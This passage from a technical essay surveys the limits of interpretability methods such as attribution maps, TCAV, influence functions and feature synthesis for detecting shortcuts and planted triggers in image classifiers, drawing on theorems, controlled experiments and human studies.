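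$$\sum_j \phi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X')\big]$$

The other is linearity, which means that if a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that scores a feature by the average effect of adding it to different combinations of the others.

People usually want to know something that these properties do not cover, namely how the output would change if a feature changed. Suppose that a model has one feature with a value of 0.5, and that the comparison input has a value of 0, where the output is also 0. Completeness then requires the score to equal the output at 0.5. Here are three models for which that output is 0.5:

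| Model | Attribution score at 0.5 | Output if the feature rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, with the output equal to the feature | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rises to 0.8 at 0.4, then falls steeply | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rises to 0.5 at 0.25, then stays flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A small increase in the feature raises the output in the steady model, lowers it in the steep one and has no effect in the flat one. All three models have the same score, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

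Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on yes-or-no tests. Suppose that a user reads the scores and decides whether the model depends on a particular feature near this input. Sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the model does depend on it, and specificity is the probability of a "no" when it does not, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

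Guessing achieves the same total, since someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The proof requires the set of possible models to include ones that differ near the input and offset that difference elsewhere, as in the table. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The result applies both to searching for spurious features and to asking what a person should change to get a different decision.

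The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. At 0.5, the gradients of the three models are 1, −3 and 0. These correctly give the effect of a very small change but are less useful for larger ones. In the earlier example of the tagged horse photograph, both gradients were 0, although removing the horse and the tag together would have lowered the score from 1 to 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly. They argue that repeated model evaluations can then work better than many complex attribution methods. A narrow question may need only a few hundred queries. If pasting a tag onto 300 randomly chosen X-rays never changes the diagnosis, we can be 95% confident that it would change the diagnosis for fewer than about 1% of such X-rays, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$. This test needs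 only black-box access to the model, but the tester must have relevant X-rays and a reason to suspect the tag.

### Rankings, short explanations and circuits

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ranking every pair) all at once. This limit applies to shortcuts, which are usually correlated with the real evidence.

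The core of the proof is short. Suppose two networks detect pneumonia equally accurately, but one relies more on the lungs and the other more on the hospital's tag. A faithful ranking must put the lungs first for one network and the tag first for the other, but a stable ranking must put them in the same order for both. No ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the order of these two features open. The proof has a machine-checked version in the Lean language.

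The paper proposes averaging the scores over many models. The result is more stable but no longer ranks the features within a correlated group. This suits someone who wants to learn which features matter in a dataset. It is less useful to an auditor, who needs faithfulness more than stability in order to tell whether one particular network relies on the tag, even if another network trained on the same data does not.

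*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that short explanations of a well-performing model cannot be completely faithful. Results of this type rely on counting. There are only 2,047 strings of ten or fewer binary digits, so explanations that short can distinguish at most 2,047 patterns of behaviour. The paper recommends aiming for useful explanations instead of completely faithful ones. The limit is not a serious obstacle to finding failure modes, because a short statement such as "adding the tag changes the diagnosis" can be true and useful without explaining anything else about the model.

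Looking inside the network in more detail does not necessarily lead to a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines attempts to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour, and working out what algorithm it carries out. In the experiments, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. The paper considers one response, which is to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or change the model's behaviour. That seems the right standard for finding shortcuts, since two different descriptions of the circuit may both correctly predict that a tag will change the diagnosis.

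### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives little indication of how often visualisations mislead people in practice. The functions in their proof are simple enough for a network to learn, but training does not produce functions at random, and it may tend to produce ones that people interpret correctly. Settling this would require a much better theory of what networks learn from real data, and Geirhos and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

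There is some evidence that real networks are easier to interpret than the worst case. Borowski and colleagues showed participants synthesised images for a unit, then asked which of two photographs activated it more strongly. Participants did better than chance, and better still when shown natural images instead of synthesised ones. However, one photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, which made the task easier than judging random photographs. These results are compatible with the theorem, which allows a decoder to be right about some functions as long as it is wrong about others. But a person looking at a synthesised image has no known way to tell which kind of function they are dealing with.

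Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets offer no guarantee either, because two models can perform identically on a test set and differ on some future input. They present visualisation as a complement to testing. They also admit they have no formal proof that prototypes will be useful for all models.

Their reply is only partly convincing. A test set does provide a statistical guarantee for new inputs from the same source. If a classifier is right on 95% of 10,000 randomly chosen images, its true accuracy on images of that kind is very likely within half a percentage point of 95%. A visualisation offers no such guarantee. But the test set's guarantee doesn't cover different kinds of images, such as those from another hospital or of a cow standing on sand, where shortcuts become dangerous. Tagade and Rumbelow are right that an average over the test set doesn't protect anyone in those cases,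 and a visualisation that leads someone to collect the right new photographs can be valuable even without a guarantee.

### Why the weights cannot say which cue is illegitimate

If we knew exactly how a model responds to every possible input, we would know which cues it relies on, but not necessarily which of them are spurious. This limit is separate from the theorems about visualisation and attribution, and better tools cannot remove it.

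Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate this with coloured images of handwritten digits. Each image has a shape, a colour and a label, all with two possible values. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%:

| Which cues agree with the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Only shape | 11.25% |
| Only colour | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

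These data could have arisen in two ways. In the first, the shape determines the label, with 25% random errors, and someone then coloured the images to match the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Shape is then the legitimate cue and colour the spurious one. In the second, the colour determines the label, with 15% random errors, and the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, so shape is the spurious cue. Both processes produce exactly the table above. A training program given only images and labels cannot tell which process produced them, and neither can someone who examines the resulting weights.

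Lin and colleagues trained models on both versions, then tested them on images where the spurious cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Knows which half each image came from? | Accuracy when shape is legitimate | Accuracy when colour is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which tries to infer the groups | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
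| IRM, which looks for cues that work equally well in every group | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

In both cases, ordinary training produced models that were about 86% accurate on the training data and apparently relied mostly on colour. This reliance severely hurt performance in one case but did little harm in the other. EIIL did well only when shape was legitimate, because its built-in assumptions happened to suit that case. Only IRM did well in both cases, and it was given labels showing which half each image came from.

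The result also applies to people who inspect the data. Someone who looked at every image and label would find both correlations, but would have no basis in the data for calling either one spurious. In practice, a person would probably say that colour is irrelevant to recognising a digit, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. The same person could apply it just as well to a list of cues that a tool had extracted from the model as to the images themselves.

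Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as the legitimate cues. That standard would not suit every task. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that used brightness to predict tides might work reasonably well.

Grouping examples by when, where or by whom they were collected can help to separate legitimate features from spurious ones, but only if the spurious features vary between groups. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the legitimate features. In one setting the paper analyses, the amount of data needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a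 quarter. Data from a few hospitals whose spurious features differ widely can therefore be more informative than data from many similar hospitals.

Zhou and colleagues also show that the search can be too slow even when the data contain the answer. If a related search problem is as hard as they assume, there are cases in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm could. This too is a worst-case result, and they describe other conditions in which fast methods work nearly as well as possible.

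The same weights can also play different roles depending on how the data were generated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, where $X_2$ is unrelated to the target $Y$ and $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best model adds the two features, because $X_1+X_2=Y$, and it uses $X_2$ only to cancel that feature's contribution to $X_1$. If the features were instead two independent pieces of evidence about $Y$, a model with the same weights would be combining that evidence.

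Many attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, can assign importance to $X_2$ in the first case, even though it is not associated with the target. Testing the model by changing its inputs can also mislead. If $Y=3$ and $X_2=2$, then $X_1=1$ and the output is 3. Changing only $X_2$ to 5 raises the output to 6, which looks like reliance on an irrelevant cue. But a case with $X_2=5$ and the same $Y$ would have $X_1=-2$, so the output would still be 3.

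Haufe and colleagues apply this to a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. To tell which, an auditor needs to know how sex is related to the other features and to job performance among the applicants. The weights don't contain that information, but an auditor could get it from summary statistics without reading individual applications.

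## Controlled experiments: can people find a flaw planted on purpose?

Researchers train a flaw into a model on purpose to measure how many flaws a tool misses. For example, they paste a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of one class. Because they know the flaw in advance, they can count both misses and false alarms.

Experiments of this kind have tested synthesised images and attribution maps, along with two other tools, concept activation and training-point ranking.

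### Testing a concept the user has in mind

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as whether "zebra" depends on stripes. The user collects examples of the concept, sometimes as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, and a set of random pictures. A program runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector $v_C$ is the direction in which this classifier's score rises fastest.

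For each image $x$ of class $k$, the program then works out how the class logit $h_k$ would change if the layer's activations $f_l(x)$ moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the logit would rise:

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C,\qquad \text{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k: S_{C,k}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two units, the gradient for one image is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so the image counts towards the score. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

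Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score counts only signs, so a concept that raises the logit slightly in every image scores 1, the same as one that decides the outcome.

TCAV needs the model's weights, examples of the concept and images of the class, but not the training set. It can test only concepts that somebody has thought of.

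### Finding the training examples behind a prediction

Training-point ranking looks for the training examples that most affected one particular prediction. If the top examples for a tagged X-ray all have tags too, the model may be relying on the tag. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example $z$ on the loss $L$ (the error that training tries to reduce) for a test example is

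$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights, and $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around those weights. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

A model with one weight, $\theta$, shows how this works. It predicts $\theta$ for every input and learns from 100 numbers whose average is 3. With the loss $(\theta-z)^2/2$, the trained $\theta$ is 3 and $H$ is 1. For a test value of 4, the influence of a training value of 6 is −(3 − 4)(3 − 6) = −3, so removing the 6 should raise the test loss by 3/100 = 0.03. Retraining without the 6 raises it by 0.0308.

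The formula assumes that training found the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and they report that the estimates stay useful when the assumptions fail. Adebayo and colleagues cite later work that found such estimates fragile in deep networks.

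Training-point ranking requires the whole training set, although people look at only a few examples per prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies this method to text classifiers and reveals that they rely on unwanted patterns, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that the researchers knew about the patterns in advance.

### A tag, two stripes and a blurred background

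Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the user doesn't know the pattern. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. In each case they planted a cue in one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to separate flawed networks, which relied heavily on the cue, from normal ones, which hardly responded to any of the three cues.

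The researchers tested four attribution methods: input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. They compared the attribution maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

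They made four comparisons:

- Known cue: the flawed network's maps of images with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method points to the cue.
- Unknown cue: the flawed network's maps of images without the cue, against the normal network's maps of the same images. A high value means that nothing in the maps would warn the user.
- False alarm: the two networks' maps of images with the cue, against each other. A high value means that a normal network looks flawed.
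- False alarm against the ideal: the normal network's maps of images with the cue, against the ideal map.

The results for bone age were as follows.

| Cue and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
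| Tag, false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it fairly well. They barely highlighted the blurred background, even though the flawed networks relied on it heavily.

False alarms are a serious problem, because the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks, which didn't rely on it. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps matched the ideal tag map slightly better (0.76) than the flawed network's did (0.71), so a user could have learned almost nothing from seeing the tag highlighted.

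The figures for unknown cues are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the flawed network's maps differed noticeably from the normal network's even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. They may well be right, because a map can change without showing anything a person would recognise as a warning, but the similarity scores don't establish this. Two normal networks might also differ by this much, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

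TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and didn't flag them in normal networks. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. To simulate a user who doesn't suspect a tag, they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, which a radiologist had marked in 325 images. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks. The researchers also tried a method that cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so users don't have to come up with their own. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tried, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

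The training-point rankings came from a simpler model that imitated the network, since influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings describe the original network only approximately. When the test image had a tag, the top-ranked training images included more tagged images for the flawed model than for the normal one. However, the flawed model also scored higher on a common measure of ranking quality, which counts how many top-ranked examples belong to the test image's own class. It scored higher because the tag links images of one class together, so a user who relied on this measure would trust the flawed model more.

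### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. The team warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues. All participants then rated whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

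| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they saw any of the three kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues report that all three reductions were statistically significant, but conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The explanations made people hesitate, but a hospital or company that needs a clear reason to stop a launch might still have launched this model.

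For training-point ranking, the flawed model's rating of 3 is little evidence that people noticed the flaw, because the normal model also received a 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV produced a one-point difference in the right direction. That difference calls for some caution, because among people who received a warning but no explanation, the flawed model's median was one point higher than the normal model's. Only the group that received a warning and used TCAV gave a rating below the middle of the scale.

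### Signs of a flaw that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain more evidence of a flaw than people notice. They first tested Adebayo and colleagues' measures on artificial heat maps. One set was ideal and highlighted the planted stripe whenever a flawed model relied on it, while another was pure noise. The measure for unknown cues gave 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one.

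Their alternative replaces the person with a program. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They generated explanations for 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, on which random guessing would score 0.5.

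The idea comes from information theory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of explanations from flawed and normal networks, the average loss of a perfect classifier, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1-D_{JS}(P,Q).$$

The divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical, in which case the classifier can do no better than chance, and 1 if they never overlap, in which case it can always be right. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of this loss because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the formula to hold.

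| Planted cue | Integrated gradients | Training-point ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes), square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes (solid objects in a room), square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise over the whole image | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

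All of these are above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the flaw was detectable from the heat maps at least 98% of the time, even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. The researchers themselves could see no obvious sign of it in those maps.

This is good evidence that the flaw leaves traces throughout a network, but weaker evidence that an auditor could use them, because each classifier learned from 70 networks with the same flaw it had to detect. An auditor who could train 70 such networks would already know the cue. It would be more useful to train the classifier on networks whose cue is a square and test it on networks whose cue is a stripe.

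### Heat maps that highlight whatever stands out

A newer experiment also found false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help to tell them apart. In the third, it never appeared.

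The networks from the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers made heat maps for all the networks with five methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation, the method behind the horse-tag discovery. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image.

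The ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one, regardless of which networks produced the maps. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while the version the networks were trained on explained only 2% to 3%. The maps gave watermarks the most importance for networks trained without any watermarked images.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to bright or sharply outlined parts of an image. To check this further, they reversed how brightness was stored, so that darker pixels had higher numbers. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but integrated gradients and two other methods now tended to give the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

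They suggest re-examining earlier successes with heat maps, including the horse tag. That case is safer than most because the heat map only suggested the tag, and the researchers then confirmed it by altering photographs. Clark and colleagues ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, so their ratio might understate how informative a method is if it marks the watermark as evidence for "dog" in one network and as evidence neither for nor against it in another.

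These results are compatible with Cardozo and colleagues' high scores. The difference between networks that relied on the watermark and those that didn't was tiny but consistent across thousands of maps. A program trained on many maps can use that difference, but a person looking at one map sees a bright watermark whether or not the network relied on it.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports similar results for sound recordings. Researchers added coughs to the training data of a speech emotion classifier, and their explanation method located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. The method also gave some importance to a cough when they applied it to a classifier trained on the original recordings. They suspect that the cough somewhat affected this classifier because its training data contained so few coughs.

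Combining many saliency maps can help show how much a cue matters relative to other cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up importance by named parts of the image, such as the eyes or the background. In its experiments with planted watermarks of varying reliability, parts such as the eyes still ranked high, which suggests the networks learned real features alongside the shortcut.

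*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes studies in which 1,150 online participants looked at a few of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict its answers on new images. One of the classifiers, which distinguished huskies from wolves, had a planted bias. Participants who saw uninformative explanations made worse predictions than those who saw no explanations.

Explanations can also make people trust a model more than they should. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people judged a discriminatory model using explanations with varying amounts of padding. As the title indicates, the padding increased support for the model.

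### Twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier

Attribution and training-point ranking can reveal a cue only if someone has an image that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthesised images can do without one. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

- Four patches. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere on a photograph, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
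- Four styles. Redrawing a photograph with the texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream".
- Four natural objects. A fork in the photograph makes it answer "cicada".

Half of the patches and styles work on only one class, such as a green star on a wallet. The patches and styles succeed on 82% to 100% of images, and the natural objects on 31% to 43%. Planting them lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

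The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods an advantage by applying them to images that contained the patches. They measured how well each method's map matched the patch's true location, and compared it with a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Of these six methods, all but the plain gradient alter the image and rerun the network, which fits the theoretical argument for querying a model directly.

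They then tested nine ways of synthesising images, none of which used a picture of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Others optimise a patch so that pasting it onto ordinary photographs makes the network give the target answer. The most successful of these draw the patch with an image generator, which keeps it recognisable. A method called SNAFUE extends this approach by searching 265,457 natural image patches for those that activate the network in a similar way.

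For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all the methods together, for 1,000 participants in all. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best average accuracy was 49%. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, then about 42% recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49.

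The version of feature visualisation in the standard software did poorly, but a version that constructs the image differently was among the better methods. Visualising the target class worked better than visualising the internal units that contribute to it. No method worked for styles.

### Four secret triggers

The network also had four triggers that the researchers kept secret for a competition. All four were natural objects, and entrants had to name them without a list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The table shows the entrants' guesses, with the target class in brackets.

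| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

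Tagade and Rumbelow entered prototype generation, which found three of the four. This is much stronger evidence for the method than their two predictions about academic gowns and mortarboards, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when there is no list to choose from. But their original version maximised the class logit, which tended to hide subtle features such as triggers behind the stronger features of the class, so they first had to change the objective and reward variety among the images. They still warn that the method may be hard to use for finding triggers at scale.

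Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that needs only a word for each concept. It uses CLIP to turn the word into a direction in the network's activations. A language model supplied a long list of words, and TextCAVs ranked them by how much more sensitive the altered network was to each word than an ordinary ImageNet network was. RFLA-Gen2, which draws patches with an image generator, used differences between the two networks' predictions. It also set a new record on the original 12 triggers.

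Clean networks are easy to obtain for ImageNet, but someone auditing a hospital's pneumonia detector usually has no second detector known to be free of the flaw. A detector trained on the same X-rays would probably have learned the same shortcut.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than real ones?

These experiments were easier than a real audit in several ways. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them much easier to find than real bugs. The searchers also knew that a flaw existed and which class it affected. In a real audit of an ImageNet classifier, they would have to examine 1,000 classes, most of which might have no comparable flaw. Survey participants also chose from a list that included the right answer, and Casper and colleagues suspect that some images that were little more than noise happened to resemble the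 correct option more than the other options.

Planted triggers are also strange. A fork has nothing to do with cicadas, so anyone who sees one in a synthesised cicada will notice it, but they might not think to question water in a picture of a duck because it looks normal.

Whether people can recognise and name the cue seems to matter more for finding a flaw than how strong the flaw is. The style triggers worked on at least 82% of images, but no method revealed them, while four of the five competition entries found the chair trigger, which worked on only 17.6%. Attribution maps and TCAV also failed on blurred backgrounds, which fits this explanation.

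A planted trigger can also be harder to find than a real shortcut. It competes with everything else the network has learned about the class, whereas a real shortcut is often part of the usual scene. For example, water appears in so many duck photographs that a typical synthesised image of a duck will probably include it. Casper and colleagues therefore leave open how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a tool.

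None of these experiments compared the tools with manual inspection, which might have done very well. To plant the fork, the researchers relabelled about 1 in 1,500 training images as "cicada", which added around 850 photographs to a class that normally has about 1,300. Someone who looked at 20 random images from the altered class would see about eight forks. An auditor without access to the data couldn't do this, but success on the benchmark still cannot show that a tool is better than manual inspection.

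### An agent that runs its own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language-model agent to run the search. The agent suggests a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, it makes new images with and without the cue. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises its explanation, for up to ten rounds. It needs only black-box access to the classifier, but it also uses an image generator and a fixed collection of photographs.

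The researchers tested it on 130 classifiers with known flaws, such as a bird detector that favours beaches. Each flaw was built in rather than learned from data. The classifier combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the cue, such as a beach, and lowers the score if the cue is missing. This gives precise control over the flaw, but the dependence may be simpler and cleaner than one a network would learn.

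The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better than explanations from earlier methods did, and they improved over successive rounds. They were less accurate for unusual flaws, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores to men, probably because the language model's learned associations influenced which cues it tried. The agent also reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers confirmed these two findings with generated images, not by altering real photographs.

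Ten more classifiers each had two cues. Five responded only when both cues were present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and the agent found both cues in four of these. The other five responded to either cue, and the agent found both in only one. Li and colleagues think the agent stops once it finds a cue that works. With a medical model, it might therefore find a genuine sign of disease and stop before finding that the model also responds to a hospital's tag.

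## Automated search for failing groups and shortcut features in classifiers

Researchers don't know in advance which class a flaw affects unless they planted it, and a classifier with 1,000 classes can make thousands of errors on its test set. Several research groups have written programs that search these errors, or the classifier's internal features, and return a short list of suspected failure modes or shortcuts. Some of these programs need no training data, but all of them need some images or text.

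### Grouping a classifier's errors

One way to find a failure mode is to ask what the misclassified images have in common. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, did this with CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a caption that match have similar embeddings. The procedure has four steps:

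1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, and record which ones it gets right.
2. For each class, train a simple linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings of these images to predict whether the original classifier is right or wrong.
3. Take the direction $w$ perpendicular to the boundary between "right" and "wrong". Images far along it on one side should be easy for the original classifier, and images far along it on the other side should be hard.
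4. Score a list of candidate captions against this direction, and keep the ones that lie farthest towards the hard side.

The score of a caption with embedding $c$ is

$$w\cdot\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert},$$

where $r$ is the embedding of a general caption such as "a photo of a person". Subtracting $r$ leaves only what the extra words add, for example in "a photo of a person with a moustache".

The linear classifier's accuracy on new images also indicates whether the errors have something in common. If they don't, its accuracy is no better than chance. When Jain and colleagues planted stronger correlations, the accuracy rose.

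In one test, a network learned to tell old faces from young ones using portraits in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data, but 89% of the images the method flagged as errors. The held-out images were balanced by age and gender. The shortcut would be harder to find in a collection with hardly any old women.

The method also works for failures that don't involve a shortcut. Jain and colleagues took 20 groups of five related classes and removed most of the training images of one class per group, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. In 16 of the 20 groups, the caption naming that class ranked as the hardest. This was a fairly easy test, since guessing among only five captions would be right in about four groups.

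On chest X-rays with no planted shortcut, the network misclassified 12.6% of the images without an effusion (fluid around the lungs). Portable-style images, in which the beam passes through the patient from front to back, made up 38.2% of these images but 55.4% of the errors, so the error rate was about 18% for front-to-back images and 9% for the others. The method picked up this difference, but it flagged 28.1% of all the images, so the network must have classified more than half of the flagged ones correctly. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network relies on the patient's position. But front-to-back images are also blurrier, and patients who cannot stand for the other kind are often sicker, so position may not be the cause.

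Jain and colleagues' method finds only the most prominent failure mode in each class. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, look for several at once. Their program divides the labelled images into slices that are similar in content, true label and prediction, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label, $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction and $S_j$ a slice. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much errors count relative to content. Suppose the classifier missed a collapsed lung in an X-ray whose content fits two equally large slices, A and B, equally well. In both slices, 90% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, but the classifier predicts "healthy" for 90% of slice A and 10% of slice B. With $\gamma=1$, the missed X-ray is 9 times as likely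 to belong to A as to B. With $\gamma=10$, it is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely, so a large $\gamma$ groups errors together even when the images look rather different.

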